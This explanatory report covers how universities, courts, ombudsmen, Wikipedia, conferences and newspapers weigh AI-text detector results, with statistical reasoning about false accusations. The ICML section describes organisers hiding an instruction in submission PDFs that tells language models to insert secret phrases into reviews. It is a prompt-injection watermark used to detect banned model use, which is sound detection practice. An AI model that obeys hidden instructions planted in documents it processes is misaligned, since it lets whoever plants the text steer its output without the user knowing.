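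A detector score is therefore evidence about the individual student, but it is usually incomplete. Unlike the rodeo organisers, a university can normally get more evidence by asking for drafts or talking to the student, so a panel that relies only on the score has chosen not to seek it.

### When a milder response needs less proof

The cost rule allows a university to act on weaker evidence if the action does less harm. Suppose a conversation does an honest student 1 unit of harm, and failing to speak to a student who used AI does 5. Then k is 0.2 and the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. At a base rate of 12%, reaching that threshold requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The admissions officers' suspicions had a ratio of about 2, so a hunch of that quality could justify a conversation, though nothing more serious. A second assessment under supervision takes more of the student's time, so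 it should require stronger evidence.

The OIA recommends a procedure with up to three stages and encourages universities to resolve cases informally and early where they can. Hao argues that institutions should agree on rules for using detectors instead of leaving each instructor to improvise. Such rules could specify which results justify a conversation and which justify a formal allegation.

The objection to a lower threshold for mild responses is that they also burden innocent people, and a lower threshold would affect many more of them. If 12% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 440 of the other 8,800, while one with a 0.5% rate would wrongly flag 44. Even if a conversation about a flagged essay did only a twentieth of the harm of a false finding, 440 conversations would do as much harm as 22 false findings.

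An informal meeting can also be more intimidating than staff intend. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a student on Reddit whose teacher had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay and believed its answer. In a video meeting, the student then had to explain to several teachers and school board members how detectors work. In the same study, students' posts about detectors expressed more negative emotion than their other posts, and some students were anxious about false accusations that hadn't happened. Reddit posts aren't a representative sample, but UK surveys cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found that women worry more than men about false accusations. Garland recommends auditing results separately for each group of students, which would show whether the same groups keep having to explain themselves.

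Informal settlements can also lead innocent students to confess. Suppose an honest student expects a 30% chance of losing a formal case, with a penalty that would do them 10 units of harm, and the university offers a warning that would do 2 in return for an admission. The expected harm from contesting the case is 3, more than the harm from the warning, so the student has a reason to confess. The panel shouldn't count a confession made under such an offer as proof that the detector was right.

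Universities could reduce the stigma by making these conversations routine. If an instructor questions every student, or a random selection, about their essays, an invitation doesn't imply suspicion. Bassett and colleagues would allow the conversation to be part of the assessment, which students would fail if they refused to take part. But they argue that students under investigation for misconduct should have a right to silence. An instructor should therefore tell the student whether a meeting is part of the assessment or the start of an investigation.

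### The cost of too much caution

Setting k very high also harms people. With k = 100, a panel at a university with a 12% base rate would never act on the better detector's flag alone. Unless it found other evidence, all 1,200 students who submitted AI-written essays would keep their marks. If the university limits the number of top grades, or awards scholarships by rank, some honest students would lose a top grade or a scholarship as a result. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* points out that failing to identify AI-generated work can also distort how people evaluate human work.

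A qualification also shows employers and the public what its holder can do. One undetected essay among 40 hardly changes that, but if most graduates had models write most of their essays, the degree would be weak evidence of any graduate's ability. Honest graduates would lose too, since nobody could tell them apart from the rest. A missed case therefore does more harm as missed cases become more common. It also does more harm in subjects such as nursing, where a graduate who lacks the necessary knowledge can hurt someone.

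Bassett and colleagues answer that detectors mainly catch students who lack the skill to evade them or access to better AI tools, and that universities can't secure any unsupervised assessment. Both points are partly right, and they suggest that how much harm caution does depends on what else the university does. If students also have to pass a supervised examination or explain their work in person, an undetected essay does less damage and the university can demand more proof. But examinations can't test everything that a long essay can, and research on contract cheating, in which students pay others to do their work, has found that even supervised examinations are not completely secure.

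## What have courts and ombudsmen required of universities?

Courts and ombudsmen mostly ask whether the university gave the student a fair hearing and had a reasonable basis for its decision. They rarely decide whether the student used AI, so either side can win without showing whether the detector was right.

### Which rules apply

A public university in the United States is part of the state, so the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process applies to it. Before taking away something the law protects, the university must tell the student the charge and give them a fair chance to answer it. How much procedure this requires depends on the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The student can also argue that the decision itself was arbitrary, but this seldom works. The federal judge in the Minnesota case described below thought courts should intervene only in "truly egregious and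 extraordinary" circumstances, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's account of the ruling.

The Fourteenth Amendment does not bind private universities, so their students rely mainly on state law and the university's promises. In New York, a judge asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, as Marber (2026) explained in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. LCW notes that California requires private schools to give students who face serious discipline notice of the charges and a meaningful opportunity to respond. Where a court looks mainly at the university's own rules, a student handbook that promises more protections creates more duties for the university.

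In England and Wales, students who have finished their university's internal appeals can complain to the OIA, their ombudsman, which applies the same principles to every university and college it covers. It checks whether the institution followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision. If not, it usually recommends that the institution make a new decision. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own ombudsmen.

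All of these protections are mainly for enrolled students. An applicant whose essay loses marks because an admissions officer suspects AI gets no hearing.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, entered Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. He joined a support programme for students with autism and similar conditions, and one of its tutors helped him with an essay for a course on world civilisation. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for misconduct, citing a Turnitin AI score of 100%. Oelze also wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, but Newby denied using it to write the essay. Both statements could be true, since Grammarly can correct a student's sentences as well as generate new ones.

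Newby's parents ran the essay through the Grammarly and ZeroGPT detectors, and he told the university that both had put the chance of AI writing at 0%. In December the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or the university would block his registration for classes.

The next day Oelze told Newby by email that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision, but "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who turned him down two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence good enough.

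On 28 January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. Marber thought the email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Adelphi had also broken its own code of conduct, which promised students an adviser of their choice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard. Newby had no such adviser, and Lacombe did not consider the two contrary detector results. The appeal was not meaningful either, because it went to the same officer who had issued the decision. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but Marber found nothing in the code of conduct that excluded cases like this one.

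Newby's lawyers called the email a disavowal of the accusation, but Oelze may only have been surprised that nobody had checked the accusation. Either way, the email exposed a gap in the procedure, because the professor thought he was making a report for the integrity office to investigate, while the office notified Newby that the professor had already found him responsible.

Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's detector was accurate, whether Newby had used AI, or whether a score of 100% could ever be enough evidence. The judge also did not find that the two scores of 0% were right. Those scores have the same weakness as Turnitin's, because a score means little without an error rate. A family trying several detectors would also naturally submit the favorable results. Adelphi's mistake was to ignore the scores instead of examining them and explaining why they did not change its mind.

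Judges elsewhere do not have to follow the ruling because the Supreme Court of New York, despite its name, is a trial court. Newby had also asked for his tuition fees back, and Marber refused every request that the order did not specifically grant.

### The expulsion of Haishan Yang

The University of Minnesota, a public university, imposed a far heavier penalty than Adelphi but gave the student a much fuller hearing. In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour written exam that he had to pass to continue. The rules allowed class materials but banned AI tools. All four graders became suspicious. LCW reports that his answers seemed unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. When the graders compared his answers with ChatGPT's, they found near-identical examples and phrasing, and several exact matches.

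Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response. The university then offered him a choice between an "informal resolution", which was expulsion, and a formal hearing. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that an advocate represented Yang at the hearing and that both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. The panel of faculty and students voted 5–0 against him on 15 November 2024, according to *Order of Dismissal* (McKenzie, 2025), and a vice provost upheld the expulsion in January. Yang, who is Chinese, also lost his right to stay in the United States as a student. *MPR News' 'A death penalty'* (2025) brought the case to public attention.

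Accounts of the detector's role conflict. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025) says that the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero. The Cheat Sheet's *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use* quotes a more cautious report, which says that, by Yang's account, professors shared detector results at the hearing. Brown, who summarises the appeal court's opinion, is more reliable. Yang complained to the court that the university had admitted an AI-probability score over his objections, but the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and on evidence of irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, not on detector evidence.

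The evidence was no easier to measure without the detector. The admissions officers' suspicions had a likelihood ratio of only about 2 when GPTZero's labels were treated as correct. Doctoral examiners who know the subject and the student may do much better, but nobody measured how often these four were right.

The matches with ChatGPT could be stronger evidence, depending on how long and distinctive they were. Students and chatbots may both use the standard example on a topic, so the graders would need to know how often the same ChatGPT answers matched the work of students who certainly wrote alone. They would also need to record every attempt, because ChatGPT gives a different answer each time and someone who asks often enough may eventually get a sentence that resembles the student's.

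Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the comparison. The chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence" at hearings. The rule is reasonable if both sides have had time to run tests beforehand. It works best when the university hands over its prompts and all the results early, including any that don't match.

Yang objected that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The Minnesota Court of Appeals replied that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months. It also rejected his complaints about interruptions, time limits and biased graders, and upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. The court asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, which is a more lenient test than the one the panel had applied, whether Yang probably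 used AI.

A federal judge had dismissed a separate lawsuit in October 2025, in which Yang asked for more than $4 million and a return to his doctorate. The judge found that detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an internal appeal satisfied due process. The judge also thought that the complaint about procedure was premature because Yang still had remedies under state law. LCW says that the dismissal was "without prejudice", which allows a plaintiff to sue again, while *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) says that the judge dismissed the claim of an arbitrary decision "with prejudice". Both would be correct if Yang could refile only the complaint about procedure.

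Yang also argued that the university had broken Minnesota's data law by giving his exam answers to ChatGPT and a detector. McKenzie, an administrative law judge, dismissed the complaint in May 2025 because Yang had cited no rule against using AI software to investigate cheating and the answers in his exhibits did not identify him. The second reason would not apply if an instructor uploaded an essay with the student's name on it.

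Yang could question the witnesses against him and have a different official hear his appeal, while Newby could do neither. If Adelphi had offered the same hearing and explained why it preferred Turnitin's result to the others, Newby would have had a much weaker case. The law firm Steptoe contrasts the two cases by pointing out that Newby's professor used a detector and Yang's relied on their own reading, but that difference does not show that judges trust professors more than software.

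### Unfinished cases at Yale and Michigan

Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur on Yale's executive MBA programme, submitted a 30-page final exam in spring 2024. A teaching assistant suspected he had used AI. *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* (Poets&Quants for Execs, 2025) reports that faculty checked the exam with a detector and found similarities to ChatGPT's answers. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* identifies the detector as GPTZero. Rignol says Yale's policies prohibit such tools because they too often flag human writing as AI-generated, particularly writing by non-native English speakers.

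A Yale committee first suspended Rignol for a year for not being forthcoming, without deciding whether he had used AI. Yale says he ignored repeated requests for the original file until the day of his hearing in November, then declined to return later that day with his laptop. When Rignol appealed, a deputy dean told the committee to also decide whether he had used AI. It found that he had and gave him an F. Rignol alleges that administrators pressed him to make a false confession and that the committee withheld key evidence.

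In May 2025 a federal judge refused to let Rignol return early and graduate with his class. The judge found that he had not shown harm that money could not later repair, and did not rule on whether Yale had treated him fairly. The lawsuit was still pending when Archer Law's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* described it in 2026, so even a win would come too late to prevent the suspension.

The Michigan case raises the question of disability more directly. The University of Michigan put a student with generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder on disciplinary probation for using AI to write course papers, and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. In February 2026 she sued under two disability laws and the due process clause, and she argues that people could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for AI. That argument may be hard to prove or disprove with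 statistics, because the detector studies above did not report error rates for students with these conditions.

By late July 2026 the court had decided only that she could not sue anonymously, as Reason reported. The judge in Rignol's case had made the same decision. A student who goes to court to contest an accusation will therefore usually have to be named publicly. The Miami Herald reports that these disputes have created an industry of lawyers who defend students accused of using AI. This does little for students who can't afford a lawyer.

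An internal appeal is cheaper and more private than a lawsuit, and it sometimes succeeds. Wallace (2026) reported in October, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, that a University of Houston-Downtown student had successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work.

### What the ombudsman expects

The OIA's *Casework Note* is the most detailed guidance on how universities in England and Wales should handle these accusations. Times Higher Education reports that the OIA published it on 15 July 2025 with summaries of six complaints.

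| Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An autistic student received zero for an essay that a detector had flagged | Upheld, and the university later cleared the student |
| An international student received zero after an oral examination | Upheld, with a recommendation to reconsider |
| A panel found that an international student had used AI and colluded with someone | Partly upheld: the collusion finding was reasonable, but the university had not shown its evidence of AI misuse |
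| A postgraduate failed a module after submitting an essay with false references | Settled when the university offered to reconsider |
| A student received zero after admitting to using AI in a dissertation | Not upheld |
| An MBA student claimed that a marker's feedback was partly AI-generated | Not upheld |

The OIA chose these cases for the lessons they offer, so they don't show how often universities get such decisions wrong. It says it still receives few complaints about AI. One possible reason is that many universities respond to a minor or first offence with education instead of punishment, which the OIA considers good practice.

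The university has to prove its case. The OIA expects it to consider a range of evidence, understand a detector's strengths and limits, and identify which part of the work it thinks AI generated. In the false references case, the student supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university treated the false references as a strong sign of AI but did not explain why the student's evidence did not persuade it. The OIA found it hard to conclude that the decision was reasonable. A panel could reject such evidence, but it would have to give reasons.

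Students must be able to see the evidence in time to answer it. The OIA says this evidence includes reports from detection software. It also wants universities to name any earlier essays they use for comparison and to explain what they think a file's metadata shows. In the autistic student's case, the OIA accepted that the panel had examined the essay itself and had not relied only on the detector. It still upheld the complaint, partly because the panel had compared the essay with other work that it had not shared with the student. The panel had gathered evidence beyond the detector's score, as critics of detectors recommend, but the student had no chance to explain the differences between the essay and the other work.

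A university may hold an oral examination, or viva, to test whether the student understands the work. The OIA says the university should usually allow for how long ago the student finished the work. To see why, suppose that 85% of honest students and 50% of those who submitted AI text could explain an essay well a week after handing it in. Students who submitted AI text would then be about 3.3 times as likely as honest students to perform poorly. If those shares fell to 60% and 40% after three months, they would be only 1.5 times as likely, so a poor performance would be very little evidence of AI use.

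The international student who received zero said that a long delay had affected their memory. The OIA also criticised the university for sharing none of its evidence before the viva, and for asking only about the subject, not how the student had worked on the assignment. The guidance recommends asking about both and requesting notes and drafts.

A recording or transcript protects both the student and the university. In the collusion case mentioned earlier, a panel mistook a remark about looking up synonyms for a confession, and the OIA discovered the error by reading the full transcript. The OIA still agreed with the university on collusion, because someone else had given the student more help than the university's proofreading policy allowed.

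Language and disability may make a student's prose look suspicious, and they may also affect whether the student understood the rules. The student in the viva case had used Grammarly and thought this was permitted because English was not their first language. The OIA did not say whether the student was right, but it criticised the university for dismissing the appeal without properly considering the point. In the collusion case, it objected that the university had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Current evidence does not establish that it is. The OIA requires universities to consider the possibility, but they may conclude that it made no difference.

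A fair procedure can also end in a finding against the student. In the dissertation case, the university considered the student's admission, draft notes, and written and spoken responses. It had a clear AI policy and had pointed it out to the student in an earlier misconduct case. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the OIA thought the penalty proportionate. Other students might conclude that denying everything is safer, so a university that wants honest answers has some reason to give credit for them.

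The MBA student complained that a marker had used AI to write feedback, citing a detector as evidence. The university denied it, explaining that markers used a standard template to keep their feedback consistent. The OIA did not uphold the complaint. Templates make honest writing predictable, so a student whose laboratory report follows one also has a good defence against a detector's result.

### Detectors in everyday use

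Few accusations reach a court or ombudsman. The Guardian asked 155 UK universities about AI cheating, and 131 replied. They reported about 7,000 cases in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students. More than a quarter of the universities did not record AI cases separately, so the true number was probably higher.

In 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported, citing internal documents, that Australian Catholic University (ACU) had recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called the figures substantially overstated but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them, which would be roughly 1,500 if the reported total was right.

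This is not the detector's false positive rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI, some dismissed students may have used it, and some honest students may have lost their cases. But it shows how much work an accusation can create before anyone clears the student. ACU said it dismissed cases in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence, and it stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Vanderbilt had already switched off the same tool.

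Other universities keep detectors as one source of evidence. The main argument for keeping them is that they can direct attention to work that deserves a closer look. Turnitin reports prompted several of the investigations in the OIA's summaries. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, who should be allowed to challenge the detector's reliability. It notes that a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, has no original text to show as the source of the student's work.

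Switching off a detector does not stop accusations. Instructors can still suspect a student, as Yang's graders did, and there is no published false positive rate for such suspicions. Some may also paste essays into free detectors that the university has never tested. A university that drops its detector therefore needs to tell staff what they may use instead. If a university keeps its detector, it needs rules on who may run it and what must happen before anyone makes an allegation.

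Universities also have to decide who judges these cases. Ohio State University sends nearly all of them to one committee, which both investigates and decides, according to the *Committee on Academic Misconduct (COAM) Annual Report* (Cravens-Brown, Miller and Whetstone). A central committee can treat similar cases alike and learn from its mistakes, which an instructor who sees one case a year cannot do. But its members may find it hard to be impartial about a case they built themselves.

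Minnesota State University, Mankato's draft *Academic Integrity Policy* would let departments set their own practices as long as they meet university-wide rules. Students could give their side, would receive a written decision and could appeal it. The draft also says enforcement must not disproportionately affect students because of their language background or disability. To know whether it was meeting that rule, the university would have to record who is accused, on what evidence and with what result.

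## How do websites, publishers and conferences act on suspected AI text?

A moderator on a large website may make hundreds of decisions a day about people who use pseudonyms and have never shown anyone a draft, while a university panel judges a few essays at a time and can question the named students who submitted them. The website may label or remove the text, withhold payments or permanently ban the user.

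Even a good detector will produce many false flags if it checks enough texts. If it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, an instructor who marks 1,000 essays a year will see a false flag about once in ten years, while a website that receives a million human-written posts a day will see about 100 daily.

Moderators have an advantage over university panels because they can often act on a text without deciding who wrote it. A website can remove an article because its references are invented, and restore it if someone corrects them. Suspending the writer or publicly accusing them requires a finding about a person, and therefore much better evidence.

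### Stack Overflow's suspensions

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Its volunteer moderators removed answers and suspended users, sometimes with the help of detectors. In May 2023 the company that runs the site told them to stop nearly all such suspensions, arguing that detectors flagged too many human answers and that the site was losing honest contributors. Many moderators went on strike in June. The strike ended in August after negotiations over which signs of AI use moderators could act on, and the ban stayed in place.

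The company had good reason to distrust the detectors of 2023, especially on short technical answers. But moderators may have other evidence, such as a new user posting a dozen long answers in an hour, and an order to stop nearly all suspensions kept them from acting on that evidence too.

### Wikipedia's specific signs

In August 2025 editors of the English Wikipedia let administrators delete some AI-written articles without the usual week-long discussion. An argument quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* was that people can generate bogus articles quickly, so editors need to be able to delete them just as quickly. The rule, known as G15, originally relied on three signs:

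- words that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- references to works that do not exist
- references to real works that have nothing to do with the subject.

Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in an article on computer science. In August 2026, The Signpost, Wikipedia's newspaper, reported that editors had amended the rule to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, a high detector score still does not qualify a page for speedy deletion. Stylistic habits such as vague claims about a subject's importance do not qualify a page either, because models learned many of those habits from human writing, including Wikipedia.

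The advice page cites research on how well people recognise AI writing from a general impression. In a study of German theses, readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and mistook 36% of the human ones for AI, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Expert readers in another study recognised 90% of AI texts and mistook 3.3% of human ones for AI, a ratio of about 27. If 5% of new articles were AI-written, an article that such an expert suspected would still have only a 59% chance of being AI-written.

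Suppose instead that a rule flags leftover chatbot phrases, and that these appear in 2% of AI-written articles and one in 100,000 human-written ones. The rule would miss nearly all the AI articles, but the likelihood ratio would be 2,000, and at the same base rate a flagged article would have a 99% chance of being AI-written. These figures are invented, but people have very little reason to write "Up to my last training update" in an encyclopedia article unless they are quoting a chatbot. The risk of a false accusation also does not depend much on a writer's natural style, so the rule is unlikely to flag the same honest person repeatedly. An accused editor can also respond to a specific sign by producing the missing source, which is impossible with a percentage.

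As with student essays, bad references are weaker evidence of authorship, but editors would want to fix them whoever wrote the article. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an article on the beetle species *Estola albosignata* whose AI-written passages cited German and French works. Both works existed, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different organism. Lebleu, who co-founded the volunteer group that cleans up AI text, told an interviewer that models now also cite relevant sources but misdescribe their contents. Volunteers can find these errors only by opening the source.

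### From one article to an editor's whole history

Wikipedia's rules on AI writing have become stricter since 2025. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that the previous guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, adopted in March 2026, prohibits editors from using a model to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing if the model adds no content, and may use models for translation under separate rules.

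The same guideline acknowledges that some people write like language models, and requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* similarly tells volunteers never to accuse someone based on a detector alone. Wikipedia therefore requires stronger evidence to punish an author than to question a text.

A third rule makes that separation harder to maintain. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo a series of an editor's changes without reviewing each one, once they have established that the editor has a history of using AI. The editor must also have been blocked for AI use, become inactive or agreed to the clean-up, or a public discussion must have approved the removal. After a block, volunteers must give the editor time to appeal, usually about a week, and wait for any appeal to end. The changes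 they remove must match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated.

Volunteers must link to a discussion that justifies the removal, and anyone can restore the text after checking it against its sources. If only the suspected editor has substantially written an article, an uninvolved administrator checks the case after five days and deletes the page. This is a reasonable way to deal with hundreds of doubtful edits, since a wrong removal is easy to reverse. But inactive editors may not be there to object, and some accurate human writing will probably disappear because nobody else has time to check it.

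### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where other researchers review each submission anonymously. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) based its decisions on 76,139 reviews. Reviewers could use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After a researcher offered a bounty for an analysis of the reviews, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) estimated in November 2025 that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half involved AI in some way.

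To check for errors, Emi ran the same program on the conference's 2022 reviews. It classed none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI. If there were 10,000 reviews in 2022, the false positive rate for the "fully AI-generated" label could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, the program would wrongly flag about 18 of the human-written reviews from 2026, too few to visibly change the 21%.

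However, testing the program on the old reviews could not show how often it wrongly flags human writing that a model has polished. Saha and colleagues found a false-flag rate of 3.1% for such reviews. If 40,000 of the 2026 reviews were of this kind, that rate would produce 1,240 false flags. The estimate of fully generated reviews would fall only from 21% to about 19%, but about one flag in 13 would be wrong.

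Measuring how common AI text is differs from accusing a writer mainly in whether individual errors have to be identified. An analyst who knows the average error rates can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total without knowing which flags are false. A reviewer facing an accusation needs to know whether their own flag is false, and average error rates can't show that.

Emi wrote that the analysis was not meant to call out individual offenders, since ICLR allowed some AI use. But Pangram published all the results on a public website. During the same review process, someone exploited a flaw in the conference's software and leaked the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. Anyone with both datasets could then identify who wrote a flagged review, a risk the analysts did not control.

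ICLR's organisers used detectors more cautiously. The day after Pangram's estimate, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to help select papers and reviews for closer checking. It would punish people only if area chairs, the researchers who oversee reviews, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. It later ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely AI-written. The chairs were to treat this as one aspect of a review's quality, as they would if it were far too short. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews would lose their place in the pool. ICLR's retrospective gives no count of flagged reviews, so the 21% remains Pangram's estimate.

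ICLR rejected submissions with invented references. Its automated checker made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore examined each flagged paper, and authors could appeal a rejection. The examiners could correct the software's mistakes by searching for the cited work, but they couldn't have checked a judgement about style this way.

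### Hidden phrases at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) imposed a heavier penalty in 2026, based on much stronger evidence. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B was assigned to Policy A. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned reviewers that their own papers could be rejected if they broke their assigned policy.

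The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission for language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. A person reading the page would not see it, but a model given the file would. For each paper, the organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. This works like a watermark, except that the conference adds the signal through the paper and needs no help from the model's provider.

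Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed this method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* because they wanted a test that did not depend on how people write. Like Garland, they worry that a detector based on style would accuse the same few people repeatedly. Here the organisers draw the phrase at random, and that draw determines the probability of a chance match, so reviewers who write like a machine face hardly any more risk of a false match than others.

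Rao and colleagues also wanted to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false accusation across all reviews. If each of 10,000 honest reviews has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, the probability of at least one false match is about 63%.

The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to limit false positives across many tests, divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% for 10,000 reviews, the risk for each review must be no more than 1 in 200,000. One watermark used by Rao and colleagues was an opening phrase chosen from 1,200 possibilities, so a human reviewer had up to a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching it by accident. That chance is too high for the watermark ever to justify an accusation under the Bonferroni correction. Rao and colleagues therefore designed a more sensitive test, which produced no false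 positives on more than 10,000 reviews.

ICML's longer list made a coincidence far less likely. The list contains about 14 billion possible pairs of phrases, so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. A review will contain several phrases from the list by chance, which raises the risk a little. For example, a review with ten of them contains 45 pairs and has about a 1 in 320 million chance of matching its paper's hidden pair. Across 30,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same figure, 0.0001, for all the reviews under Policy A.

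They found the phrases in 795 reviews (about 1% of the total), written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. A person inspected every match, mainly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just mentioning the hidden instruction. A reviewer could come across it without using a model, by copying the page's text or using screen-reading software.

ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases, and deleted all their other reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", who review in connection with their own submissions. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

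The matches meet any of the standards of proof discussed earlier, but only for the claim that a model contributed to the review. Agarwal and colleagues make no judgement about a reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review, and didn't need to, because Policy A banned every use. Policy B allowed a model to read the paper and polish the reviewer's own comments, so under that policy the same two phrases could have come from permitted use.

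Rejecting a reviewer's papers is harder to defend than finding that the reviewer broke the rules. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the rejection of all of a reviewer's submissions regardless of merit, though their co-authors may have done no reviewing and known nothing about the breach. Agarwal and colleagues describe the human checks and thank reviewers who admitted the violation, but mention no hearing or appeal before the rejections. Even a false match probability of 0.0001 does not account for mistakes such as linking a review to the wrong person, which a short period for replies could catch.

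The count of 795 reviews is also a minimum. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the result, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think the method caught only the most careless users. ICML's 1% is therefore compatible with Pangram's 21% for ICLR, which also comes from a different conference with different rules and a different method.

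### AI text in newspapers

Newspapers also face the problem of distinguishing a general trend from an individual case. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram 2.0 to classify 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram's founders, Emi and Spero, co-wrote the paper. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles "AI-generated" and 3.9% "Mixed". The combined share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

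To check for errors, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, and it flagged five (0.10%). The true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.23%. At those rates, between about 170 and 390 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false positives, and the estimate of 9.1% would fall to 8.9% at the lowest. But the opinion articles came from three national newspapers, so they are weak evidence of the error rate on the formulaic local reports that make up part of the larger collection.

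The researchers also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels, so if Pangram flagged a journalist's article, GPTZero would disagree more than one time in five. The researchers think the detectors differ mostly in how they label text that mixes human and AI writing. If so, many of the disagreements are about how much AI contributed rather than whether it did. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since both detectors could make the same mistake.

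A flag also seldom shows that a journalist broke a rule. The researchers found that of 200 newspapers with flagged articles, 12 publicly allowed AI use, two prohibited it and 186 had no public policy. AI text can also enter an article without the reporter's knowledge. One article that Pangram classified as human-written contained a quotation that looked AI-generated, probably because the person quoted used a model to write it.

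Checking facts is more useful to an editor than trying to prove authorship. Russell and colleagues found invented or incorrect claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and in five of 100 labelled human-written. A flag is therefore a good reason to check an article, and an editor who finds a fabricated quotation can act on it without establishing whether a person or a model made it up.

Russell and colleagues say their results are not accusations against individual journalists or outlets. But they link to examples and describe some replies in a named advice column as AI-generated, and readers who see the name may not remember the disclaimer.

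Public disputes in 2026, such as those over the lost book deal and Substack's treatment of suspected writers, have been about individuals rather than averages. A publisher can decline a manuscript because it doesn't like the prose, but before canceling a contract because it believes a model wrote the book, it should show the author the evidence and ask for drafts, as a university would. Once an accusation is public, the author may lose readers whom a later correction won't reach.

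### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some of these writers a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. It covers hosting services, which store material that users supply, and gives users further rights against online platforms, which also make that material available to the public.

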